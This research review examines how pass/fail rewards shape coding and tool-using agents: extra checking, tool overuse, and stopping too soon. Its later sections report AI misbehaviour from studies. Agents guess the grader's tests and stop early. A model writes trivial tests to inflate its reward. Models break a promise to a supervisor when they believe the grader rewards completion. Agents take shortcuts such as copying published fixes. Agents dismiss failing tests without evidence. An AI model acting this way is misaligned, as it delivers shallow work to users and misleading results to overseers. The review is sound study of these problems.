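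Comparing the rules also shows which part of SWE-agent's extra work was useful. A version that waits for four passes on the same patch saved 32–35% of the cost and lost between 0 and 0.6 points. The differences between the rules' results give approximate figures for each stretch of the run.

| Stretch of the SWE-agent run | Share of total cost | Gain in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| From first pass to second | 6% | 2.6 points |
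| From second pass to fourth | about 20% | about 2.6 points |
| After the fourth pass | about 34% | about 0.2 points |

The first stretch was cheap insurance, while the last took more than half of the money spent after the first pass and achieved almost nothing. The counts are small, since 2.6 percentage points is ten of 386 runs and 0.2 points is about one.

During a run, an agent has to estimate the value of the next check before making it. *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) does this by tracking the probability that the patch is correct and updating it after each check. A check is informative if correct patches pass it much more often than wrong ones. Suppose a patch has a 0.70 chance of being correct, and a test passes 95% of correct patches but also 80% of wrong ones. A pass raises the chance only to about 0.73. If the test passed just 20%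 of wrong patches, a pass would raise the chance to about 0.92.

Across nine coding benchmarks, this method did best when the final check was resource-intensive and the lighter checks were informative but imperfect. When the final check used few resources, running it every time was better.

### Classifying the extra work of a particular agent

These results suggest a way to decide whether an agent's extra work is harmful, useless or worthwhile. Each label describes a type of work across many runs.

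1. Save the patch after every command, as the full difference from the original code, including staged changes and new files. Choose an event that the agent can see, such as the first passing self-test, as the start of the extra work. If the agent mostly tests with its own scripts, choose an event that covers them.

2. Measure how often the event occurs (r), how often the patch changes afterwards (u), and how much the later work costs. The product r × u is the largest possible effect on the solve rate in either direction. If it comes to half a point and a loss of one point is acceptable, there is no need to run any hidden tests: the work can't be buying enough to matter.

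3. Otherwise, run the hidden tests on the patch at the event and on the final patch, for the runs where the two differ. Count the repairs and the breakages. In SWE-agent, 24 wrong patches became right after the first pass and 3 right ones became wrong. The net gain of 21 in 386 runs is the 5.4 points that the first-pass rule lost.

4. If breakages clearly outnumber repairs, the work is harmful. If the net effect is close to zero and the confidence interval is narrow, it is idle. If repairs clearly outnumber breakages, divide the total extra cost by the net number of repairs. The work is worth its cost if the result is less than the value of a solved task.

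5. If the interval is too wide to choose between these, collect more runs before removing the work. The two-pass rule in mini-SWE-agent is in this position.

6. Repeat the calculation for shorter stretches, such as from the first pass to the second. An average over everything after the first pass would have hidden the difference between SWE-agent's useful second pass and its nearly worthless final third.

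The third step doesn't count any benefit that the hidden tests don't check. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), tests that agents had added or strengthened caught 22.7% of the planted bugs that the benchmark's own tests missed. If the project keeps those tests, the time spent writing them may be worthwhile even when the solve rate doesn't change.

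## Testing whether the reward causes the extra work

The extra work measured so far could have causes other than the reward. The agents also learned from human-written text and example transcripts, and they run under prompts and software that influence how much they check. To isolate the reward's effect, researchers would have to change the reward and keep everything else the same.

### What a causal test needs

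Researchers train several copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same algorithm, prompt, tools, group size and step limit, but give each copy a different reward.

| Copy | Reward | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 1 if the hidden tests pass, 0 otherwise | The case in question |
| Charged | The same, minus a small charge per step | To see whether a charge reduces the extra work |
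| Shuffled | The same 1s and 0s, reassigned at random within each group | To see what training does when the reward carries no information |

If termination lag grew as much under the shuffled reward as under the pass/fail one, something else in the training would have to be the cause. If the copy trained with a penalty for extra steps takes fewer of them, that shows the reward can control those steps, but something else may still have caused them.

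Researchers need to train with each reward several times, using different random seeds, because results can vary between runs. They also need to measure the extra work at regular checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The method Cim and colleagues used on finished models would work at any checkpoint, since it requires only the saved patches and the hidden tests.

The set of solved tasks changes during training, which can distort the average lag. Suppose an early checkpoint solves 40 easy tasks with an average lag of 10 steps. A later one solves the same tasks with an average lag of 8 steps, plus 20 harder tasks with an average lag of 25. The overall average rises from 10 to 13.7, even though the agent now stops sooner on the tasks it could already solve. Comparing only the tasks that both checkpoints solve avoids this distortion.

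Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, because the set of questions their models got wrong shrank and got harder during training. When the models called a tool, their success improved little on the questions still unsolved at each checkpoint, but substantially on the fixed set of questions they had failed at the start.

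Counting checks per run can also mislead. If an agent checks its work once after each solution and never otherwise, raising its solve rate from 40% to 60% raises the average from 0.4 to 0.6 checks per run, even though the agent still checks each solution only once. Researchers should therefore count checks per solved run.

### Habits, prompts and other causes

Models already do some unneeded work before this kind of training begins. Zeng and colleagues gave a range of models a Python tool and tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct called the tool about once per question, even on questions it usually answered correctly without the tool. GPT-5.2 called it about once in every ten such questions.

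The choice of training tasks can also teach a model to make extra tool calls. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to rotate and flip document images until they were upright. When the training set mixed altered images with originals, the model averaged 6.98 tool calls on a test set of altered documents and scored 67.1%. When every training image had been altered, it averaged 4.26 calls and scored 79.4%.

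Prompts and scaffolds (the software that runs the model as an agent) have separate effects, as the differences between SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent suggest. Even describing a tool can change accuracy. When Ma and colleagues put the instructions for an image-cropping tool in the prompt but blocked its use, average accuracy fell by 5.8 percentage points for one model and 13.0 for another, compared with prompts that didn't mention the tool.

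An agent may also check too much if it underestimates its own work, as in the earlier example of a patch that was better than the agent believed.

### Tool calls under an outcome-only reward

Zeng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the reward matters. They study "tool overuse", which they define as calling a tool when the model's own knowledge is sufficient or when the call provides no new information. They argue that one cause is an "outcome-only" reward, which depends only on the final answer.

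The comparison of finished models is weak evidence that the reward causes the extra work. Models trained with RLVR to use tools averaged 1.42 tool calls on the easy GSM8K questions, 65% more than the 0.86 for general-purpose open models. But one of the four RLVR models, ReTool-32B, accounts for nearly the whole gap. It averaged 3.09 calls, and the other three averaged 0.87.

The training runs are more informative. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on example transcripts, then trained them on competition mathematics with an outcome-only reward. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that gives every token the same weight and discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. During the reward training, the 7B model went from 2.2 to 6.8 tool-call turns per AIME problem.

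The table gives the average number of tool-call turns at different stages, with accuracy in brackets. "Original" means before both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The charged versions had further training, described below.

| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 1.5 (60.7%) | 1.4 (10.4%) | 1.5 (2.9%) |
| 7B, outcome-only | 2.2 (92.3%) | 4.5 (40.0%) | 8.6 (23.3%) |
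| 7B, charged | 0.3 (92.4%) | 2.3 (35.8%) | 2.5 (24.2%) |
| 32B, original | 1.0 (91.4%) | 1.4 (23.3%) | 1.4 (15.0%) |
| 32B, outcome-only | 0.5 (94.1%) | 3.2 (56.9%) | 4.1 (54.7%) |
| 32B, charged | 0.1 (94.9%) | 1.5 (59.2%) | 1.7 (53.3%) |

Most of the growth in tool calls under the outcome-only reward was on the competition problems, where accuracy also rose a lot, so some of the extra calls probably helped. On the easy GSM8K questions, the 7B model's calls rose only slightly and the 32B model's fell by half, so the reward didn't increase tool use everywhere.

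Zeng and colleagues sampled the fine-tuned models many times before reinforcement learning and estimated the most calls the models needed to reach a correct answer. They used this estimate to judge how many calls were reasonable. After reinforcement learning, the models consistently exceeded it. However, the estimate depends on which problems the earlier models could solve and how they solved them. A model that has learned to solve harder problems may have a good reason to make more calls.

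### Charging 0.05 per call

Zeng and colleagues then continued training the outcome-only models with a penalty for each tool call. A correct answer scored 1, minus 0.05 per call, and a wrong answer scored −1. The 7B model's tool-call turns during training fell from 6.83 to 2.77. Averaged over the three benchmarks in the table, its calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The 32B model's calls fell from 2.8 to 1.1, and its accuracy rose slightly.

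The penalty for a tool call is small, but it has the most effect on questions that the model already answers well. Let p be the chance of a correct answer without a tool and p′ the chance after one call. The expected reward is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, for answering immediately and 0.95p′ − (1 − p′), or 1.95p′ − 1, for calling the tool first. The call therefore raises the expected reward only if p′ is more than 2 / 1.95, or about 1.026, times p. A model with a 90% chance of answering correctly without the tool needs a gain of about 2.3 percentage points, while a model with a 10% chance needs only about 0.3. The 7B model's results fit this pattern, since its calls fell by 86% on GSM8K but by 49% on the 2024 AIME.

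The result shows that this kind of model can solve these problems without the extra calls. It doesn't fully isolate the reward's effect, because the run that penalized calls also used groups of 32 rollouts instead of 16 and started from a model that had already finished one round of reinforcement learning. A cleaner comparison would continue training from the same model under both rewards, with the same group size and number of steps.

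The paper also compares groups of 8, 16 and 32 rollouts, and the models averaged between 4.7 and 5.1 tool calls at every size. This suggests larger groups alone don't reduce tool use, but the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the rollouts are, changed along with the group size. It's also unclear from the description whether these runs included the penalty.

Accuracy stayed stable when the model was penalized for calls, but that model also had more training, in which it may have learned to do without the calls it dropped. The earlier model might have lost accuracy without them. The 7B model's score on the 2024 AIME did fall by 4.2 points, but that is 10 answers out of 240, since the test has only 30 problems, each attempted eight times.

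These experiments count every tool call, including those the model makes while still searching for the answer, so they don't separately measure work after success. Researchers could narrow the count by finding the first tool output that contains the correct answer and counting only the calls after it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the findings may not apply to tools other than a Python interpreter used for mathematics.

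### Models that misjudge what they know

Zeng and colleagues' second explanation for tool overuse is that models don't know which questions they can answer without tools. To test this, they had each model answer every question 1,024 times without tools, then compared its accuracy with how often it called tools when they were available. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions it got right more than 90% of the time without tools, but often made no calls on questions it got right less than 20% of the time.

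To correct this, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. The preferred responses used at most one tool call, and the rejected ones used many. After this training, ReTool-32B made 82.8% fewer calls and its accuracy rose by about 3 points. Qwen3-8B made 22.7% fewer calls and its accuracy rose by 1 point.

The preference pairs favoured fewer calls, so the models may have learned to call tools less without learning to judge their own abilities better. A change in preference training removed most of ReTool-32B's extra calls, and a change in the reward did the same for the Qwen2.5 models. These remedies suggest different causes, and both can't be the only one, so a successful remedy is weak evidence about what caused the extra calls.

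The two explanations are compatible, since an outcome-only reward doesn't correct a misjudgement that leads only to harmless extra calls.

### Visual models that stopped using tools

Experiments on questions about images produced the opposite result under a similar reward. *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) comes closest to changing only the reward. The researchers started every run from Mini-o3, a model that had already learned to zoom in on parts of an image, and trained it on about 1,200 questions about the three-dimensional layout of scenes. One run rewarded only correct answers, and another added a bonus when the model used the zoom tool and answered correctly.

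| Training | Rollouts that used the tool, start to end | Final or best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 20% to 2% | 59.2% |
| Correctness plus tool bonus | 20% to 100% | 59.9% |
| Correctness only, tool banned | None | 58.1% |
| Correctness plus a term favouring varied output | 20% to 3% | 62.9% |

The reward had a very large effect on tool use, and rewarding correctness alone made tool use almost disappear. Long rollouts that hit the limit and failed can't explain the decline, because the software left them out of the update. Sample averaging can't explain it either, because the loss gave each token the same weight. Kim and colleagues saw similar declines on a larger set of spatial questions and on questions about medical images, where the model had a wider set of tools.

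Banning the tool lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, even though the model trained with it rarely used it by the end. Kim and colleagues suggest that early tool use gave the model useful experience that it could later apply without the tool. But the accuracy difference is small and could reflect variation between training runs.

Dong and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for correct answers but none for tool use. It often skipped the tools and guessed from the original image, and sometimes it zoomed in once without changing its answer. When they added a bonus for tool use, the model made more calls, but it often gave its answer first and used the tools afterwards. The bonus probably caused this extra work, since it specifically rewarded tool calls.

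The paper also lists earlier visual systems, most of which averaged one tool call or fewer per question. Some of them received bonuses for using tools, and one averaged 5.5 calls, so the list doesn't show how a correctness-only reward affects the number of calls.

Ma and colleagues' results help explain why a pass/fail reward might reduce some kinds of work. They trained two visual models with GRPO and this kind of reward, then tested 21 checkpoints with and without a crop-and-zoom tool. This let them count the questions the models got right only with the tool and those they got wrong only with it, much as one might count what a coding patch fixes and breaks.

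Training changed the tool's effect mainly by making the models less likely to get a question wrong with the tool when they could answer it without the tool. They didn't become much better at using the tool on the questions that remained unsolved. Changes in the tool's effect accounted for only 30% of the total change in accuracy for one model and 22% for the other. The rest of the change also appeared when the models worked without tools.

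This fits the earlier point that a pass/fail reward discourages harmful work but not idle work.

### Does training amplify whatever goes with success?

A pass/fail reward may amplify whatever behaviour already accompanies success in the model's own attempts, which could explain both the rise in Python calls and the fall in zooming. Whether a behaviour increases or decreases would then depend on the starting model and the tasks, as with the push towards length.

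Consider a group of N rollouts in which the model reaches the same point and either calls a tool or doesn't. Let u be the share that call it. If those rollouts pass at a rate p₁ and the others at a rate p₀, the total advantage of the rollouts that call the tool is

push towards the tool = N × u × (1 − u) × (p₁ − p₀) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 6 of 16 rollouts call the tool and 5 of those pass, compared with 4 of the other 10, the push is about +3.3. If only 2 of the 6 pass, compared with 7 of the other 10, it is about −2.8. The reward is the same in both cases, but it makes the tool more common in the first and less common in the second.

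The formula may also explain why habits persist. When only 2% of rollouts use a tool, about 15% of groups of eight contain at least one that does, so training rarely compares using the tool with not using it. Similarly, if a coding agent reruns its tests in every rollout, there are no rollouts without the reruns to compare against.

But a behavior can be more common in successful runs without the reward strengthening it. Suppose a coding agent has a habit of printing the date before it submits, mostly in runs where its self-tests have passed. The date command would then be more common in successful runs. But from any given point, runs with and without the command pass equally often, so the rewards' effects on the habit cancel on average, as they did for the quick fix and the checked fix.

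This limits the earlier suggestion that useless checks could increase just because they accompany correct answers. For them to increase consistently, there must be another cause. The algorithm may be biased, for example through unequal weighting or clipping, or the model may learn to check where checking helps and then continue the habit where it doesn't.

A habit carried over from training could explain the 7B model's results in the tool-overuse experiments. The model trained on competition problems, where Python probably helps, and then made more Python calls on grade-school problems too. The 32B model didn't show this pattern. The comparison also includes the effect of earlier fine-tuning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

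Dong and colleagues' main experiment offers better support for the idea that starting habits matter. They first trained a model to use visual tools accurately by rewarding the tool calls themselves, then switched to rewarding only correct answers and the required format. Tool calls typically became more frequent after the switch, whereas the model trained on answers from the start often skipped the tools. This is probably because tool use raised the chance of a correct answer only when the model was skilled at it.

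In a smaller experiment, Xu and Wang (2026, *Learning to Use Tools*) studied checking more directly. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. When an example solution in their fine-tuning data was already correct, they added a calculator call to confirm it. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward based on the final answer. Calculator calls rose from less than one per rollout to about one, and accuracy also rose.

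In one successful attempt, the model works out that (99 − 11) / (48 − 46) equals 44, verifies the steps in writing, and then confirms the result with the calculator. Fine-tuning had taught it to make this kind of final check. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened the habit, but the count could also have risen because more attempts reached a solution worth checking. Xu and Wang didn't train a comparison model with a different reward.

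RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group, produced the rise in calculator calls. With the version of GRPO tested, both the reward earned and tool use collapsed after about 30 training steps. The algorithm and its settings can therefore determine whether tool use rises or collapses, even when the reward function stays the same.

Researchers could test amplification more strictly with a harmless command such as date. They could fine-tune an agent to run the command before submitting in half of its attempts, then train several copies with a pass/fail reward. If the command became more common in nearly all of the copies, the training procedure would be reinforcing idle work. If it became more common in some and less common in others, the habit would be drifting without a consistent push from the reward. To test for carry-over, researchers could train an agent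 on hard tasks where rechecking helps, then measure how much it rechecks on easy ones.

### Coding agents during training

A literature search found no training run in which researchers counted, at successive checkpoints, the steps a coding agent takes after it succeeds. The closest result compares total steps per run before and after training.

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) found that Kimi K2.7 Code took fewer steps after training with GSPO. The median number of steps per run fell from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE, where agents add new features to existing projects, and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. Accuracy rose on both benchmarks, and the reward didn't penalize steps. In the runs the researchers examined closely, the trained agent tested the stated requirements more thoroughly, so better checking doesn't necessarily require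 longer runs.

Their reward, however, was the share of requested checks that passed rather than pass/fail, and it dropped to zero if the agent broke existing behaviour. A patch that met 3 of 12 requirements earned 0.25. The step counts also include failed runs, so the agent may have spent less time on tasks it couldn't solve but stopped no sooner after success. GSPO's tendency to favour short successes could also have contributed.

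A full causal test on coding agents would be demanding but feasible. Comparing two rewards, with three training runs for each, five checkpoints per training run and 200 tasks per checkpoint, would require 6,000 evaluation runs, about as many as Yang and colleagues used to study stopping rules. Training would cost more than evaluation, since Mehta and colleagues used 64 high-end GPUs.

Some training software already collects part of the data the test needs. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with a pass/fail reward in three coding frameworks, and its solve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose by 5.8 to 9.4 points. Their software records the agent's runs during training and reports why they ended. Researchers could use such records to count steps, but they would also have to save and test the intermediate patches.

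A first version of the test could use Countdown, which would take much less compute. Xu and Wang's 100-step RLOO run with the calculator took 9.2 hours on a single GPU. A program can detect the first correct expression, so researchers could count the calculator calls that follow it at every checkpoint, with and without a penalty in the reward.

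## Checking for the opposite fault: stopping too soon

An agent that stops too soon leaves the task unfinished, and a pass/fail reward discourages this only when the grader fails the unfinished work. In the SymPy example, the half fix scored 0 because the hidden tests covered more than the one equation in the issue. Some researchers suspect that agents learn to do just enough to pass, and the evidence comes from several different kinds of study.

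### An account from someone training agents

In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* (2026), Yuqian Fu describes a failure seen while training and evaluating large coding agents. In its reasoning, the agent would guess which tests the evaluation was likely to run. It then wrote a couple of easy tests and ended the run as soon as they passed, without covering edge cases or meeting the real requirement. Agents producing other kinds of work similarly guessed roughly what the user expected and, after very few steps, handed over something that barely met it.

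Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by exploiting a loophole. The agents did too little, but they didn't rewrite the tests, hard-code the expected answers or tamper with the reward, so a monitor that looks for cheating would have found nothing wrong.

This is one practitioner's observation. Fu gives no counts and doesn't compare agents trained with different rewards. Fu says the cause is unclear and that the problem tends to get worse in larger, more capable models. Forcing agents to continue, or giving them better example transcripts, often helped a lot, which suggests that they were capable of more than they did.

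Fu quotes a description of similar behaviour from Anthropic's model card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which uses the term "agentic laziness" for models that stop too early, give incomplete answers or cut corners. That definition doesn't include a cause either.

### When the agent's own tests count

Fu also cites an experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to write easy tests. The model, based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, worked on each programming problem in two steps. It first wrote test cases, and earned a reward if they were valid and correct, however little of the problem they covered. It then wrote the program, and its reward for that step depended partly on whether the program passed its own tests.

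Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the first step partly on the reward from the second. The model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass, such as a set of tests that all had the same correct output. Fu gives the example of a function tested only on an empty list, which passes if it always returns an empty list. Across ten training runs, the measured reward was high, but the programs scored poorly on thorough, held-back tests.

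Farquhar and colleagues then trained each step only on its own reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step would be later. The measured reward was lower, but the programs did much better on the held-back tests.

The model in this experiment gained directly from easy tests, but an agent graded only by hidden tests doesn't, because its own tests don't affect the reward. The result therefore supports Fu's explanation only where the agent helps set the standard for its own work. For the explanation to hold elsewhere, the agent would have to stop early because it believes the hidden tests are easy too.

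### Acting on beliefs about the grader

Fu attributes early stopping to a more general tendency called reward seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model representing its grader and "conditioning its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards". In one example, a user asked an OpenAI model for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 after stray text in the input suggested that a grader would reward even numbers.

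Reward seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A reward seeker behaves well if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. A model can also cheat out of habit, without reasoning about a grader, for instance by always marking difficult tests to be skipped.

Models don't always state their beliefs about the grader, so Højmark and colleagues changed those beliefs and measured what happened. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded a certain style of Python code and the user or developer preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The difference between the copies is the "grader gap":

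grader gap = how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it − how often it uses that style when the grader prefers the alternative

In both cases, the grader and the other party want opposite things. A positive gap therefore means the model tends to side with the grader, and a negative gap means it tends to side with the other party.

The researchers applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow during training. Gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed small, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

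The same method worked for a more serious choice, in which the model could complete a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. According to Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. The figures for an earlier checkpoint were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

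This is good evidence that beliefs about a grader can change what a model does, and that their influence grew during this run. But the experiments didn't measure when agents stop. They also didn't compare this run with one that used a different reward, so they can't show that a pass/fail reward was responsible. Researchers could study stopping with the same method. They could give one copy of the model documents about graders that run only shallow tests, give another copy documents about graders that test exhaustively, and compare how much each copy checks its work before submitting.

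Developers' newer statements are more about awareness of graders than about early stopping. Højmark and colleagues cite two of Anthropic's 2026 system cards, its reports on its models. Anthropic reported that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. It also reported that Fable 5 increasingly tracks whether it can exploit its environment for reward, and that this can affect its behaviour. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in an August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how they would be scored.

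One result that Fu cites is harder to fit with Fu's explanation that coding agents stop early because they recognize a shallow evaluation. In an OpenAI training run without safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, which are closer to ordinary coding tasks, the share stayed at zero. The model might still have suspected a test without saying so, but the result is weak support for Fu's explanation.

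### What a passing self-test is worth

An agent can also stop too soon because it overestimates its own work. *FeatureArc* gives evidence of this from ten coding agents that built 73 software features in stages. At each stage, the agent received a new specification and extended its own earlier code. It never saw the hidden tests or learned whether it had passed them.

The agents ended 73.8% of stages on a passing self-test. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages and 45.2% of stages where the last self-test failed. These figures imply that about 77% of the stages that passed the hidden tests ended on a passing self-test, as did about 70% of the stages that failed them. A passing self-test was therefore very weak evidence that a stage would pass the hidden tests.

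About 540 of the roughly 920 misleading passes came in stages that followed a failed one. When an agent failed one stage and ended the next on a passing self-test, that second stage passed the hidden tests only 24.5% of the time. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent did not detect the earlier error. Agents also worked only slightly more after a failed stage than after a passed one, with the median number of tool calls 4–18% higher for nine of them.

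Broader testing helped, but many stages still failed. Stages passed 54.9% of the time when the agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion, compared with 42.1% when they covered only some. The researchers examined 239 stages that failed the hidden tests even though the agent's checks covered every criterion and its last self-test passed. None of these stages came immediately after a failed one. The most common cause was faulty logic or a misread specification, which accounted for 54.4% of the failures. Missed cases or partial implementations accounted for another 24.3%.

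The agents usually had the information they needed. In a sample of 60 of these stages, the first requirement the agent failed was stated outright in a specification in 34 cases, followed from the specifications in 12, and followed from the code the agent started with in 14. Rerunning the same tests wouldn't have found these mistakes, but comparing the tests' expected results with the specification might have.

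Some errors were easier to catch. In 236 of the 1,304 stages that failed the tests for new behaviour, the hidden tests didn't compile with the agent's code. The agent was responsible in 228 of these, often because it had left out a function or used the wrong type. About three-quarters of the missing names appeared in the current specification or an earlier one, so the agent could have discovered with a simple search that its work wasn't finished.

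*FeatureArc* compares already-trained agents and doesn't test how their training rewards affected them. Its results could be explained by an agent trusting its own tests too much at least as well as by an agent having guessed the grader's standards. These two problems may also need different remedies. An overconfident agent needs better evidence about its work, while a reward seeker might produce better work as soon as it expected stricter grading.

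### Graders that accept too much or too little

Even an agent with an accurate view of its grader can stop too soon if the grader is weak. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that any grader only approximates what people want. As an agent improves during training, it finds more cases where the grader's verdict differs from what people want, so a grader that worked well at first can stop giving useful guidance. For example, a pass/fail reward gives the same score for fixing a bug as for hiding its symptoms if both pass the tests.

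The team trained a coding agent with and without a monitor that penalized shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix. Without the monitor, the share of runs the grader passed could stay high even as the share of those passes obtained without shortcuts fell sharply late in training. Averaged over three benchmarks, 28.6% of the final agent's runs passed by using a shortcut and 40.2% passed without one. With the monitor, 0.6% passed by using a shortcut and 60.5% passed without one. This was cheating rather than stopping early, but a high pass rate could also hide a decline in thoroughness.

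The Qwen Team also found agents thinking about the grader, much as Fu describes. In 8.8% of rollouts on its training tasks, the agent reasoned about the hidden tests or the grading process when deciding on its patch. One agent considered whether to restore a test file, since the grader might replace it anyway. These rollouts passed 56.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all rollouts. The 30.0% of rollouts that tailored the code to visible tests passed 51.6% of the time.

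The reward therefore gave no obvious advantage to agents that tried to guess the tests. But the figures combine different tasks, and agents may reason about the grader more often on hard ones. Researchers would need to compare pass rates within each task to know whether GRPO encourages or discourages this behaviour.

Graders can also be too strict. In one training task that the Qwen Team examined, the whole description was "do-while loop", but the hidden tests also required support for several bitwise operators. A test for another task accepted only an output message with a spelling mistake. An agent that failed these tests may have stopped at a sensible point.

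Language models used as graders can also reward incomplete work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared models that judged whether coding agents had met a list of requirements. GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as compulsory. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 were more permissive and sometimes overlooked missing steps. On average, 20.6% of the models' errors on coding tasks overlapped, so changing the judge could change which incomplete work earns a reward.

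### The same reward with a lax and a strict grader

The same reward can produce both faults, as a simple example shows. The patch from the earlier worked example starts with a 0.80 chance of being correct, and successive checks raise that to 0.892, 0.937 and 0.959. Suppose a strict grader accepts every correct patch and no wrong ones, while a lax grader accepts every correct patch and 90% of the wrong ones.

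Let q be the chance that the patch is right and a the share of wrong patches that the grader accepts. The chance of passing is

p = q + a × (1 − q)

If a check raises q to q′, the chance of passing rises by

p′ − p = (1 − a) × (q′ − q)

With the strict grader, the first check adds the full 0.092 to the expected reward. With the lax one, it adds only a tenth of that, 0.0092, because the grader would have passed most of the errors the check repairs. If a check is worth doing only when it adds more than 0.02, the agent should do three checks for the strict grader and none for the lax one.

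The agent usually doesn't know which grader it faces, so it has to estimate. If it thinks the grader is lax with probability ℓ, it should multiply each improvement in q by 1 − 0.9 × ℓ. The table shows how many checks seem worthwhile for three values of ℓ, and what happens with each grader when the agent does that many.

| Agent's belief | Checks | Chance the patch is right | Chance of passing if the grader is lax | Chance of passing if the grader is strict |
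|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly lax | 0 | 80.0% | 98.0% | 80.0% |
| Lax or strict, equally likely | 2 | 93.7% | 99.4% | 93.7% |
| Certainly strict | 3 | 95.9% | 99.6% | 95.9% |

An agent that wrongly expects a lax grader stops too soon and lowers its chance of passing by about 16 percentage points. One that wrongly expects a strict grader over-insures, running three checks that raise its chance of passing by only 1.6 points. The agent in the middle row always runs two checks, which is one too few for the strict grader and two too many for the lax one. Training on a mixture of weak and thorough tests could produce an agent like this if it can't tell which kind it faces.

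Work that adds little to the reward may still be valuable to the user. Under the lax grader, three checks barely affect the reward, but they raise the chance that the patch is right from 80.0% to 95.9%. Someone who judged those checks only by the benchmark score might remove them and end up with a worse agent.

Without the 0.02 penalty for each check, checking would earn slightly more reward than stopping early even under the lax grader, so a lax grader alone doesn't make early stopping the best policy. It does make the benefit of checking much harder to learn. The first check produces one extra success in about 11 attempts under the strict grader and one in about 109 under the lax one. If training misses the smaller difference, the agent could end up stopping early without ever forming a belief about the grader.

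Strict graders can encourage agents to do extra work besides checking. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), an agent passes a step only if it satisfies every check, and most graders also retest behaviour from earlier steps. When the task is to make code faster, the output must be correct and the speed-up must exceed that of a reference solution. An agent that didn't know this threshold would have good reason to keep improving code that was already correct. An agent often graded on unstated requirements, like those in the tests for the "do-while loop" task, might learn to add features nobody requested.

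### Telling premature from sensible stopping in a log

The number of steps after the last edit doesn't show whether an agent stopped too soon. An agent that submits after one well-chosen test may have better evidence than an agent that runs ten weak tests. The table lists better signs, several based on the labels *FeatureArc* uses to classify runs.

| What to look for | Suggests sensible stopping | Suggests premature stopping |
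|---|---|---|
| Timing of the last relevant test | After the final edit | Before the final edit, or no relevant test at all |
| Ability to detect the bug | The test fails on the original code and passes on the patch | The test passes on both |
| Coverage | Each requirement has a matching check | The checks cover only the example in the issue |
| Expected results | They come from the specification | They come from the program's own output |
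| Failing tests | The agent fixes the cause, or shows that the test already failed before its changes | The agent calls the failure unrelated without checking |
| Stated reason for stopping | The agent refers to the requirements and its evidence | The agent refers to what the grader will probably run |

In *FeatureArc*, 367 stages ended on a failing self-test, and in 321 of them the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. It had run the same test on the stage's starting code in only 23 of those cases. Some of its explanations in the other cases may have been true, but the agent had no good evidence for them.

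Developers can automate much of this review. *FeatureArc* used three language models to label each run and took the majority view. Across 180 stages, a human reviewer who hadn't seen the labels agreed with them 91.7% of the time on why the agent stopped and 89.4% of the time on how well its checks covered the requirements. The agent's stated reason for stopping warrants more caution, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it.

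A log can show whether an agent's decision to stop was reasonable, but not whether its patch was right. An agent may check every requirement and still miss a bug, or submit an untested first edit that happens to be right. The hidden tests help separate these cases if they match the task. Some benchmarks make the comparison easier by giving agents one set of tests and holding back another. In *SpecBench* (2026), for example, the visible tests for a database check each type of query separately, and the hidden tests combine several types. A large gap between the two scores would be a reason to check whether agents stop once the visible tests pass.

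The most direct test is to make the agent continue. Developers can sample runs that ended early, give each agent the same neutral instruction to keep working, and run the hidden tests on its patch before and after. Unlike a replay, this needs new model calls. The sample should include correct patches as well as wrong ones, to show how often continuing breaks a working patch. If many wrong patches are fixed and few correct ones break, the agent was stopping too soon. If most wrong patches stay wrong, the agent probably lacked the ability or information to fix them, and more steps alone wouldn't have helped.

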